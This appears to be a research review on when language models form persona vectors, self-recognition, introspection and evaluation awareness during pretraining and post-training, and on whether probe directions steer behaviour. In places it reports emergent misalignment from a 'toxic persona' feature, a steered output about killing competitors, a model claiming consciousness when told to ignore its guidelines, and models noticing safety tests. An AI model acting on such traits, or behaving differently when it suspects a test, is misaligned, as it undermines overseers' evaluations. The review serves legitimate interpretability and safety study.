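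Models may also represent their own conduct separately from that of others. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built one vector from Qwen 2.5-7B's own altruistic choices and another from its expectations of altruism in other players. The expectation vector was better at changing the model's predictions about other players, which suggests the two vectors are only partly the same. A vector built from predictions about Alex could be closer to either kind, and steering base checkpoints with more text about Alex can't show which.

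Their work also shows that scoring text alone can mislead. Steering toward forgiveness made Qwen's answers sound more forgiving to the judge, but in a game about trust the model sent less money to a partner who had betrayed it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scored only short passages of prose, and some of their steered examples read like pulp fiction. Asked to continue a sentence about Alex and his business competitors, the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them. *Open Character Training* (2025) similarly likens the evil personas in earlier steering work to cartoon villains. A direction that makes a model write villains may be quite different from whatever would make it quietly act against its users.

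Later training can nevertheless make a model behave like the fictional villains it represents. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces this partly to a "toxic persona" feature that activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activates such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. By strengthening individual features, they made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

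The helpful assistant seems to have similar origins. Lu and colleagues extracted a direction that separates the default assistant from other roles in finished models. When they used it to steer the base versions, those models began to describe themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Lu and colleagues infer that post-training added the association with being an AI. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also interpret their results as support for the persona selection model, according to which post-training selects one of the characters that a model learned to simulate in pretraining. That account predicts early vectors, but they would also exist if post-training built the assistant's values largely from scratch, because predicting human text requires some grasp of character.

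It isn't clear which entity's character is in question. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss whether a mind associated with a language model, if there is one, would belong to a single conversation, to a persona within it or to a persona across all conversations. If a base checkpoint can continue text about either Alex, it's not obvious which persona's values matter.

Steering effects could even give the wrong impression of when a trait becomes a default. Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits in two finished assistants and found that steering added little to traits the models already showed strongly, including all nine related to carrying out tasks, such as being goal-oriented. During training, a trait's steering effect could therefore shrink just as the trait becomes part of the model's normal behaviour.

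## When models come to represent themselves

A base model could represent a cruel Alex and a kind one in detail without representing itself. Researchers use "self" for at least five abilities, which need not appear together. The table gives an example of each and a way to look for it in a pretraining checkpoint. These tests can't rely on a chat template, the markers that indicate where each turn of a conversation begins and who is speaking, because a base model has had little or no training on one.

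| Ability | Example | Could a base model have it? | A test without a chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person grammar | Keeping track of who "I" is in a story | Yes, from ordinary text | Probe a later word that two versions of a sentence share, to see whether the subject was "I" or "she" |
| Knowledge about language models | Knowing that they predict text | Yes, if its training text discusses them | Probe true and false statements about language models |
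| Marking text as its own | Different activations for the same passage in an assistant turn and a user turn | Possibly, but no speaker in its training text is the model | Put one passage after different plain-text speaker labels, or compare passages by the model with passages by another |
| Recognizing its own text | Saying correctly whether it wrote a summary | Possibly, but it may not answer questions reliably | Show solved examples first, or measure how confidently it continues its own text and other text |
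| Detecting its internal states or a test | Reporting a change that researchers made to its activations, or noticing that a prompt is an evaluation | Possibly | Ask in plain text with "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, or probe matched test and non-test prompts |

First-person grammar and knowledge about language models don't amount to self-knowledge. A base model can describe how language models work without applying the description to itself, just as a patient can know a great deal about a disease without knowing that he has it.

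A model marks text as its own if its activations for a passage depend on whether the passage counts as its own. It recognizes the text only if it can use that difference to answer a question about the source. "Its own" can mean text that the model generated, or text that a conversation attributes to the model, whoever wrote it. During pretraining, a model never processes its own output, so it has no obvious reason to learn to distinguish its own text in either sense.

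### Talk about AI during pretraining

The closest thing to a history of self-reference through pretraining comes from generated text and word probabilities rather than linear probes. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) tested 34 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and 32 of OLMo 2 1B on the same forty items. Many were about inner life, in formats that a base model can continue, such as a question followed by "A:" or a story in which someone questions a chatbot. These prompts produced 1,250 continuations per checkpoint.

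Pythia was trained on text that predates widespread chatbot transcripts, and only 62 of its 42,500 continuations contained a first-person statement about being an AI. Šekrst read all 62 and judged them accidental. In OLMo 2, such statements were absent at 1 billion tokens and present by 147 billion. They then made up between 0.5% and 3.6% of continuations for the rest of pretraining, with no further growth, and about three quarters of them came from the story prompts. The base model mentioned an AI in the third person far more often, in 29% of its continuations.

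After SFT, the share of continuations with a first-person statement about being an AI jumped from 1.8% in the final base model to 31.1%. A simple explanation is that the phrase "as an AI language model" is far more common in the SFT data, where it occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens, than in Dolma, which Šekrst used as a stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining text and where it occurs 0.28 times per billion. The phrase never occurs in Pythia's training corpus of 383 billion tokens. When Šekrst gave the SFT model the same prompts without its chat template, the share fell to 7.1%, so most of the new self-description depended on the format.

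The finished model's statements about itself were also inconsistent. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human's day in 24 of 25 attempts. These statements are poor evidence for or against a stable self-representation. A linear probe might still find one, but Šekrst didn't examine activations.

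### The same message in three roles

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct work on activations. The researchers put the same short text in an Assistant message, a User message or a System message (where developers usually place instructions), so that only the role and its formatting differed. They wrote the texts themselves, as neutral descriptions with no "I" or "you", so a model's "own" message here is one that the conversation attributes to it.

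At each layer they measured the distances between the activations for the three versions. D_AU is the distance between the Assistant and User versions, and D_AS and D_US are the other two distances. The ratio for the Assistant version is

R_A = D_US / [(D_AU + D_AS)/2]

with matching ratios for the other roles. Suppose that the User and System versions are 1 unit apart and the Assistant version is 4 units from both. Then R_A is 0.25 and the other two ratios are 1.6, so the Assistant version is the odd one out. A layer carries what Li and colleagues call a self-index if R_A is the smallest ratio for at least 80% of 75 held-out texts. A model has a self-index if some layer beyond the first third of its depth meets this test, either on the message or at the point where the model starts to answer.

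Thirteen of 25 open-weight models had one. It also affected their predictions when nobody asked about the source. For small differences, the gap between two next-token predictions should grow with the square of the distance between the activations that produce them. At the last layer, the gap between the Assistant version and the other two should therefore be about 1/R_A² times the gap between those two, or 16 times in the example. This estimate and the measured ratio had a rank correlation of 0.94 across the 25 models.

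To test recognition, the researchers asked who had written the message, offering the answers "You (the AI assistant)", the user and the system. They counted a model as recognizing its messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for Assistant messages than for either other kind. Seven models passed, all with a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, all seven would fall among the 13 with probability

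C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) = 0.004

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The calculation treats the models as independent, although several come from the same developer. The seven also differed widely. After written reasoning, gpt-oss-120b answered "you" for 97% of its own messages and none of the others, while EXAONE-4.0.1-32B did so for 17% and at most 5%.

The researchers then edited the activations of six of the seven models, one of them both with and without written reasoning. At each layer they found the eight directions along which Assistant and User versions differed most, and applied

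x ← x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

where x is the activation vector for the Assistant version, y is the vector for the same text as a User message, and the columns of B are the eight directions. The edit copies the User version's position along those directions and leaves everything else alone. In every case, the rate of "you" fell to 7% or less. The reverse edit made models more likely to claim a User message, but it closed anywhere from 9% to 126% of the original gap. Eight random directions changed the rate by at most 15 percentage points. The edited models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers, so the edits had not simply damaged them.

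These results show that the models use the information in those directions to answer the question. They are weaker evidence of a self, because the question identifies "you" as the AI assistant. A model could answer by reporting the role of the turn, much as it might report which character in a play had spoken. Li and colleagues partly address this with a guessing game in which the writer of a message claims to have chosen the secret number. If the message is in an Assistant turn, the model should wait for a guess; otherwise it should guess. Four of the edited models passed the entry test for the game, and edits could shift which part each of them played.

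Chat templates also complicate the result, because all seven models that recognized their messages have templates that add something to an assistant turn besides the role name, such as an empty block for reasoning. In Qwen3.8-27B, removing that block lowered the probability of "you" from 0.79 to 0.10 when the model answered without reasoning, and the self-index remained only in some early layers. When the model reasoned first, it still attributed 63% of its own messages to itself. But Gemma-4-31B, whose template adds no such formatting, recognized its messages in a second version of the test, in which the message answered a user's request instead of opening the conversation.

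Li and colleagues tested 25 finished chat models but no base models or intermediate training stages, so the study can't show when the self-index forms. They suspect it comes from training that rewards a model for keeping its own records apart from other text, such as reinforcement learning on tasks with tools. They propose comparing checkpoints from before and after such training. In the main test, the finished versions of OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 2 13B and Apertus 8B had neither the self-index nor recognition, so there may be nothing to trace in their pretraining checkpoints. The study did not include Olmo 3.

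### Recognizing generated text

Researchers disagree about whether even finished assistants can recognize text they generated. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the earlier findings as mixed. In one experiment, models could to some extent tell their own writing from that of people and other models. In another, they chose the answer that seemed best, whoever had written it. Scores also depend on test design. For *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models wrote 100 texts each, so a model that denied writing any of the 1,000 would be right 90% of the time.

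Some evidence suggests that post-training helps models recognize their own text. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), Ackerman and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B Instruct could do this in a range of tasks, while its base model did poorly. But a base model may fail such a test because it is bad at answering questions.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) avoid this problem by measuring the entropy, or uncertainty, of a model's next-token predictions. If a model's predictions are less uncertain when it reads its own answers than when it reads other models' answers to the same questions, it responds to the difference, whether or not it can report it. They compared Olmo 3 32B after each stage of training, using answers to 20 prompts formatted as an assistant turn, a user turn or plain text.

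- The base model showed essentially no difference between its own text and other models' text.
- After SFT, entropy was lower on its own text, but only in an assistant turn. In the other formats it was higher.
- After DPO, entropy was lower on its own text in all three formats.
- After RLVR, the difference was larger in all three.

When five finished models read one another's answers, each had the lowest entropy on its own, so the effect does not arise just because some models write more predictable text than others. Familiarity is harder to rule out, because a model's own text consists, almost by definition, of tokens to which it gives a high probability. G. and Lindsey found that a run of unsurprising tokens lowers entropy even in a base model, and they suggest that post-training could amplify this by making the model more confident in assistant turns. What they call self-recognition might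 then require only familiarity, without any representation that the text is the model's own.

Reported recognition seems to work differently from unspoken recognition. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could often identify when researchers had written the opening of its answer. When they changed its stored activations for the user's request to make the request appear to match the inserted opening, the model stopped reporting the insertion. The change had its full effect even without the part along the directions for surprise and entropy, which had no effect on its own. Unspoken and reported recognition could therefore emerge at different times.

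### Detecting a change in the activations

Researchers can study a model's access to its own internal states by creating a state and asking the model about it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) steered models with vectors for concepts such as "bread", told them that someone might have injected a thought, and asked whether they detected one. A model that always answered yes would be counted as detecting every injection, so a useful measure subtracts the false alarm rate from the detection rate.

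The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported detecting a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. The base and SFT versions of Olmo 3.1 32B also had many false alarms and couldn't distinguish trials with an injection from those without. After DPO, false alarms fell to nearly zero and the model detected some of the injections. Macar and colleagues then trained further copies of the SFT model on 5,000 preference pairs to find out which part of DPO was responsible.

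| Olmo 3.1 32B version | Detections minus false alarms (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Released SFT model | −11.5 |
| Released DPO model | +9.8 |
| SFT model plus new DPO | +14.4 |
| SFT model plus more SFT on the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| SFT model plus DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| SFT model plus DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |
| Base model plus DPO, without SFT | +8.4 |

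To get this benefit, the model had to learn from the contrast between better and worse replies. Training on the preferred replies alone didn't produce it. The model didn't need SFT first, and the effect persisted when any one domain was removed from the preference data.

The ability is modest, since the released DPO model both detected an injection and named the right concept only 3.5% of the time. Part of what DPO adds may be a tendency to answer no. In Gemma, the researchers found "gate" features that promote a negative answer and other features that suppress the gates when a concept is injected. The base model lacked this circuit. The finished model may also detect more injections than it reports. After Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

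A linear probe can't show when this ability begins. Because the researchers add the concept vector to the activations, a probe at the same layer could detect it in a base model or even an untrained network, which would not be evidence of introspection. The change after DPO is in whether later layers use the added vector to produce a correct report.

### Mentioning that a prompt may be a test

Evaluation awareness develops differently. Researchers tested versions of Olmo 3 32B on 444 safety prompts, mostly harmful requests and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and sampled eight responses to each prompt. A language model judged whether the written reasoning mentioned that the prompt might be a test. The measure counts suspicion that a user is probing the model's limits as well as suspicion of a formal evaluation.

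Such remarks were rare at all five pretraining checkpoints. Even at the last one, they appeared in only about 1.2% of the responses that contained reasoning in the required format, although the share of responses in that format had grown from none to 68%. The remarks were much more common after SFT. DPO reduced them sharply, and RLVR increased them again, by about half on average across five sets of prompts. Olmo 3.1 Think, which had about three more weeks of RLVR than Olmo 3 Think, made such remarks nearly twice as often.

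The SFT increase probably comes from imitation. Another reasoning model wrote the example replies, and 21% of its replies to a set of 6,735 safety prompts mentioned a possible test. The fall at DPO is harder to explain. On the same prompts, 8% of the preferred replies contained such a remark, compared with 1.6% of the rejected ones. DPO learns from the difference between the two, so it should have made the remarks more common. One suggestion is that the model still learned from the many preferred replies that lacked such remarks, but another difference between the two groups could also be responsible.

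A model can represent a prompt as a test without stating this in its output, so the pretraining figures don't show that base models fail to distinguish tests from ordinary requests. Researchers could check for the distinction directly by training a probe on matched pairs of test and non-test prompts.

### Why the stages differ

The studies of Olmo 3 give different answers partly because they measure different behaviour. Imitating example replies during SFT can make a model confident in assistant turns and teach it phrases about being an AI or being tested, but it gives the model much less reason to answer no when asked about an injected thought. DPO taught Olmo 3 when to say no, and extended its lower entropy on its own text to text outside assistant turns. RLVR trains the model on answers it generates itself, which could encourage it to respond differently to its own text, but the effect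 on entropy was already present before that stage.

The evaluation-awareness results also come from a different model series (Think) than the results on injected thoughts (Instruct). The two series share a base model but have separate post-training, so "after SFT" refers to a different model in each. A single date for self-knowledge would hide these differences, and each date depends partly on when the model learned to express what it represents.

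### Recognition centres on the Assistant character

If a model does recognize its own text, it may do so as one of its characters. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarize 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model then read the summaries, as one of these characters or as the default Assistant, and judged whether it had written them.

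As the Assistant, the model gave a probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's summaries but only 0.05 to having written the pirate's, although the same network had written both. The probability tended to be lower the further a character's average activations were from the Assistant's, with a correlation of −0.88. The Assistant also tended to claim the base model's summaries, about as confidently as its own. It seems to have judged whether a text was something the Assistant might write.

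The Assistant also mattered when the model played someone else. For the most distinctive characters, the best predictor of a claim was a difference in entropy (H):

ΔH = H(Assistant reading the text) − H(character reading the text)

A model playing a pirate tended to claim it had written a text if the pirate's predictions were more certain than the Assistant's would have been. G. tried 22 other characters as the reference in place of the Assistant. For seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the Assistant was among the three best references. The Assistant was a poor reference for characters that resemble it, such as the professor. G. interprets the pattern as the model comparing two hypotheses, that the current character wrote the text or that the Assistant did. This evidence is correlational and comes from one model.

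Other results also point to the Assistant. G. and Lindsey found the lowest entropy when the default Assistant both wrote and read the text. In Macar and colleagues' tests, Gemma detected injected thoughts most reliably in its normal assistant format. It still detected them without speaker labels, though less often. When the prompt was a story about an AI, it began to report thoughts that nobody had injected.

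This makes base models harder to test, because they have no Assistant as their default character. Searching early checkpoints for the finished model's self-recognition might fail because the character it depends on doesn't exist yet. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) varies what "self" refers to and measures the consequences, so what counts as the model's self may also be adjustable.

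### Reflection and knowledge of what one knows

Researchers have traced self-reflection through pretraining, but by this they mean checking and correcting a line of reasoning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo 2 at three sizes on six sets of problems. The prompts contained either reasoning with deliberate mistakes or the model's own earlier wrong solution, and ended with "Wait," to prompt a second look.

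At least one response explicitly identified a mistake in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set when the mistakes came from elsewhere, and in 154 when they were the model's own. This criterion is easy to meet, but accuracy also rose with more pretraining. The two conditions aren't equally hard, because the second used only problems that every tested checkpoint of that size had got wrong. More importantly, success in either condition doesn't require self-recognition, because a model can find an arithmetic error without knowing who made it.

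*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar ability in the finished base model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model reconsidered its reasoning in 0.6% of cases by default, but in 18.6% when the researchers inserted the start of another model's reasoning. Activations just before a "wait" also formed a separate group from activations at similar points where no "wait" followed. This suggests that a base model can represent that it is about to reconsider, even though it rarely does so unprompted.

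A model's knowledge of what it can recall is closer to self-knowledge. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) fitted linear probes to predict, before the answer appears, whether a model would recall a fact such as a film's director. They tested this on checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B taken 5,000 steps apart. The probes' accuracy was at baseline for the untrained network. It then rose quickly and levelled off on their training examples, but improved more gradually on the test examples.

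In the finished Pythia-1.4B, the probe had a test accuracy of 83.1%, but always guessing the more common label would give 80.3%. The AUROC of 0.84 is better evidence of a real signal, since it doesn't depend on how common each label is. But the probe may be detecting how famous a film is rather than anything about the model, because models recall facts about famous films more easily than facts about obscure ones. A stricter test would compare facts the model recalls with equally common facts in the training text that it doesn't recall.

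### The missing series

No published study appears to have fitted a linear probe for a model's own identity across the pretraining checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo or a similar suite. Šekrst tracked text and probabilities, and Tamoyan and colleagues probed for recall. *From Imitation to Introspection* (2024) fitted linear probes for ten concepts related to self-consciousness, including belief and self-reflection, in four widely used models, but did not follow these concepts through training. There is therefore no onset date for self-identity to compare with the early dates for persona vectors and moral content, though its onset could also be early.

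Researchers could produce such a series with existing checkpoints. At each one, they could sample passages from the model, collect passages on the same topics from another model of similar ability, train a probe on the first model's activations to tell the two sets apart, and test it on new topics. They would also need to measure the lexical floor and fit the same kind of probe to the other model's activations for the same passages. If both probes did equally well, the passages would differ in style, and the result would not be evidence of self-recognition. Matching the passages by the probability the model assigns them would help separate recognition from familiarity.

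A second probe could test whether the model applies facts about language models to itself. Contrasting "I am a language model" with "I am a carpenter" would not be enough, because the probe could tell the sentences apart by their wording alone, and a base model may treat them as lines spoken by two characters. It is unclear what would count as the model's own "I" in text that no one has attributed to it, so recognition of generated text is probably a better starting point.

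G. and Lindsey found that a model's own text had almost no effect on entropy in finished models of about 2 billion parameters, and that the effect grew with model size. A negative result in a small Pythia model would therefore be weak evidence about when larger models come to recognize their own text. Olmo 3 32B is a better candidate because its finished version shows the effect.

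## Whether a direction that can be read also changes behaviour

Persona vectors steered Olmo 3 after only 12.6 billion tokens, which suggests that a direction may change behaviour almost as soon as researchers can find it. But in *Lagged Coupling*, a study of Pythia, Xun (2026) found directions that a probe could read almost perfectly at every checkpoint tested, yet pushing the activations along them rarely affected the model's answers, even at the end of training.

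### A preregistered test in Pythia

Xun tested six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Xun preregistered the measures, thresholds and decision rules. The models had to produce a particular answer token in four families of tasks. The first varied only the format of the answer, and the second added distracting cues. The third required an answer that conflicted with what the model would otherwise predict, and the fourth added related but wrong material.

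The study took three measurements. The first is the AUROC of a logistic probe, with weights w, on the activations a at one layer. The second uses the model's own output. The answer score is

s = z(answer) − largest z(any other token)

where z is a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Xun calculated how well s separated the two labels, again as an AUROC. For the third measurement, the activations were pushed along the probe's own direction, scaled to length 1:

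a ← a + λ · w / ‖w‖

e = average of (s after the edit − s before it)

Z = (e − μ) / σ₀

Here μ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the same effect for random directions of equal length. A Z between −2 and 2 counted as no detectable effect.

The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model from step 1,000 on. The table gives the other two measurements for the three largest models.

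| Step | Answer AUROC: 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B | Steering Z: 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.52 | −2.68 | −1.88 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.51 | −2.48 | −0.55 | −2.43 |
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.00 | −0.36 | +0.63 |
| 8,000 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 | −0.91 | +0.80 | +2.49 |
| 16,000 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.66 | +0.75 | −0.17 | −0.31 |
| 32,000 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.75 | +0.72 | +0.70 | +1.04 |
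| 64,000 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.82 | +0.45 | +0.51 | −0.06 |
| 143,000 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 | −0.56 | +0.45 | −0.56 |

The models' answer scores rose slowly, and the 12B model's score passed 0.9 only at the final checkpoint. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It raised the answer score in one, the 12B model at step 8,000, and lowered it in four, all at step 1,000 or 2,000.

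With 48 tests and a cut-off of 2, chance alone would produce about two detectable effects, so five is not many. But the early harm is consistent. All 12 values of Z at steps 1,000 and 2,000 are negative, which would happen about one time in 4,000 if the signs were random and independent. From step 4,000 on, 21 of the 36 values are positive, with no clear pattern.

The two preregistered hypotheses concerned a single onset for each model. The first was that the onset shifts with model size, but the estimated slope was +0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.60 to +0.87. The second was that the milestones move in a consistent direction during training, but three of the six models showed such a trend, so there was no majority either way. Both results were therefore indeterminate under the rules set in advance. Xun argues that a single onset can't describe reading, answering and steering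 if each develops at its own pace.

A replication on two sizes of OLMo 2 found the same pattern, but weaker. Under the rules, a replication with fewer than three model sizes could be rated no higher than "weak".

### What a perfect probe reads at step 1,000

An AUROC of 0.99 so early in training suggests that the probe is detecting something simple. At the same step, Pythia-6.9B's truth probe was still at chance. Xun describes the tasks as controlled contrasts of answer format, so the prompts for the two labels may differ visibly, for example in a word or template. Held-out examples would share that difference. The steering result would then be unsurprising, because a direction that distinguishes templates need not affect the answer.

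Pythia's step-0 checkpoints, which have random weights, would be a good test of how much of a probe's score comes from training, but the study starts at step 1,000. In *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), probes for one of two geometric properties scored between 0.72 and 0.74 on pretrained models, only slightly higher than the 0.68 to 0.69 they scored on models with random weights.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, used stricter controls and still found a gap between probes and answers. They compared each probe with one fitted at step 0, one fitted to the prompt's tokens alone and one fitted to random numbers. Their explanation for the gap is the output matrix, which holds one vector w for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the product h·w, where h is the final activation, so between two checkpoints it changes by

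Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

A model can therefore start giving the right answer because its activations improved, its output matrix improved, or both. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", an activation from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B favours "is" when combined with that checkpoint's output matrix, but "are" when combined with the final checkpoint's matrix.

In Pythia, the output matrix reorganizes most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining, a window that includes step 1,000. To test whether the matrix causes the delay, He and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast the matrix learned. The gap closed sooner when the matrix learned faster. Steering also acts through this matrix, so its effects could be weak or erratic early on, before the matrix has settled. But an unsettled matrix can't easily explain why Xun's answer scores were still rising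 after step 64,000, or why steering had no detectable effect at the end.

### Late steering in CrystalCoder

In an earlier study, *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) also found that steering began to work late in training. They examined checkpoints of CrystalCoder taken every 15,000 steps. They first fine-tuned each one briefly on conversations, because the base checkpoints did not give meaningful replies.

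The researchers paired short scenarios that evoke one of six emotions with scenarios that evoke another, and subtracted the final-token activations within each pair. Their steering vector was the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they varied most. They multiplied this unit-length vector by 40 and added it to each of the top ten layers. ChatGPT then rated the emotion in the replies, with a steered reply from the finished chat model as the reference for a score of 10.

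Steering toward anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Surprise, disgust and sadness took longer, and their effects were weaker. Prompting could make the model express anger earlier in training than steering could.

The same study built vectors from right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Steering with these vectors lowered accuracy at early checkpoints, much as steering lowered Xun's early answer scores. On OpenBookQA, it began to help 65% of the way through training. On the reading test RACE, it began to help at 90%, and on the easy and hard versions of the science test ARC, at 98% and 99%.

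Reading and steering with these vectors improved at about the same time. The vectors were poor at first, and test activations showed little alignment with the anger vector before 48% of pretraining. After 68%, the alignment was strong in the upper layers.

The dates also depend on the steering settings. In the finished chat model, adding the happiness vector at seven layers left the reply neutral, while adding it at eleven made the model gush about friendship. An early checkpoint might therefore appear impossible to steer when a different strength or a few more layers would work. She and colleagues used the same strength throughout, without adjusting it for the norm of each checkpoint's activations.

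### Keeping track of facts in a prompt

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) studies information that exists only in the prompt. A typical prompt pairs six names with six one-word tasks, continues with distracting text and ends with "The task for [name] is:". Guessing among the six tasks gives an accuracy of 0.167.

The researchers fitted two kinds of probe at a middle layer. A full-state probe reads the whole activation h. The other reads only Uᵀh, where the columns of U are a few directions along which a small change in h would most affect the correct answer's lead. They found these directions by calculating the gradient of that lead through the remaining layers.

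The full-state probe became more accurate than the limited one during training in all five Pythia models tested, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Full-state accuracy ended between 0.65 and 0.71 in the models with at least a billion parameters, but it stayed near chance in the two smaller ones, so the growing gap there means little. The researchers excluded Pythia-2.8B because some of its public checkpoints contain duplicate weights. Xun found the same fault and switched to an intact copy.

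The information that the models accumulate may affect their output, even though at first it seems not to. U doesn't identify everything the model uses, because gradients describe only small changes and these gradients were calculated using the correct answer. The output can also contain the information when the answer is wrong. Suppose a label Z is either 0 or 1, and a model gives the answer "zero" a score of 0 and the answer "one" a score of Z − 2. The model always answers "zero", but the score for "one" reveals the label.

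Ravulapalli and Chadha looked for this in Pythia-1.4B. On questions the final checkpoint got wrong, a classifier trained on the scores of the 25 possible answers did about as well as one trained on the final activation. They had only 20 training examples per answer, so they could have missed a modest difference. In a second version of the experiment, they also detected no difference between when the probe started to succeed and when the model started to answer correctly, though the probe's accuracy rose faster and further than the model's.

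They then tried to correct the model's wrong answers by adding a vector, built from the probe's weights, to the activation. The vector pointed away from the answer the model had given and toward either the correct answer or the probe's best guess. It was half as long as the activation.

| Model and step | Wrong answers | Repaired, correct target | Repaired, probe's guess | Repaired, random direction |
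|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, step 1,000 | 324 | 9 (3%) | 3 (1%) | 5 (2%) |
| 1.4B, step 8,000 | 298 | 239 (80%) | 56 (19%) | 12 (4%) |
| 1.4B, step 143,000 | 271 | 241 (89%) | 174 (64%) | 21 (8%) |
| 6.9B, step 1,000 | 221 | 29 (13%) | 18 (8%) | 5 (2%) |
| 6.9B, step 8,000 | 214 | 98 (46%) | 35 (16%) | 7 (3%) |
| 6.9B, step 143,000 | 182 | 159 (87%) | 100 (55%) | 15 (8%) |

By step 8,000, steering Pythia-1.4B toward the correct answer fixed most of its errors. Steering toward the probe's guesses at that step slightly lowered overall accuracy, from 25.5% to 23.8%, because it also made some correct answers wrong. Much of the later improvement from steering toward the probe's guesses may therefore come from better guesses rather than a more responsive model.

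### Comparing the conflicting results

| Study | Model | Direction | Length of the edit | What the researchers measured | First clear success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xun | Pythia | Probe weights | 1 | Score of one answer token | No lasting effect |
| Ravulapalli and Chadha | Pythia | Probe weights, toward the correct answer | Half the activation | One answer token | Step 8,000 (17B tokens) in the 1.4B model |
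| She and colleagues | CrystalCoder, briefly fine-tuned | First principal component | 40, at ten layers | Emotion in a reply, or multiple-choice accuracy | 65% to 99% of training |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B | Difference of means | 0.3 to 0.5 of the average activation | Trait in up to 64 tokens of text | 12.6B tokens |

The studies conflict less when their checkpoints are compared by number of training tokens. Xun's first three checkpoints come after 2.1, 4.2 and 8.4 billion tokens, and Olmo 3 had not yielded a persona vector by 8.4 billion either. The studies still disagree from Pythia's step 8,000 onward, where Xun found a detectable effect in only one of 30 combinations.

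#### How the direction was found

The best direction for a probe is often a poor one for steering. In the toy model of true and false statements, the logistic probe used the direction (1, −1) to cancel the effect of sentence length. Adding that direction to an activation also lowers the second number, which has nothing to do with truth. Adding the difference of means, (1, 0), changes only the first number.

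Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes in three finished models:

w(r) = (Σ + rI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀), scaled to length 1

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two classes, Σ measures how much activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small r gives a direction adjusted for that variation, and a very large r gives the difference of means. In the toy model, w(r) is proportional to (r + 8/3, −8/3), so its direction turns from (1, −1) at r = 0 toward (1, 0) as r grows.

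One study compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) had already reported that difference-of-means directions affected a model's output more than logistic regression directions of similar accuracy. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights can also rely heavily on directions that have no effect on the output.

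This could explain some of Xun's null results, but probe directions sometimes work for steering. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), logistic and difference-of-means directions for compassion were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.99, because the two classes separated cleanly. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a truth probe's direction from a finished model flipped 18.1% of its answers. Ravulapalli and Chadha also used probe weights, and their edits worked in Pythia.

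A weak probe is also an unlikely explanation. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that removing a direction with a probe score of 0.778 changed behaviour, while removing directions with scores of 0.632 and 0.710 did not. Xun's probes scored far higher than all three.

#### The size of the edit

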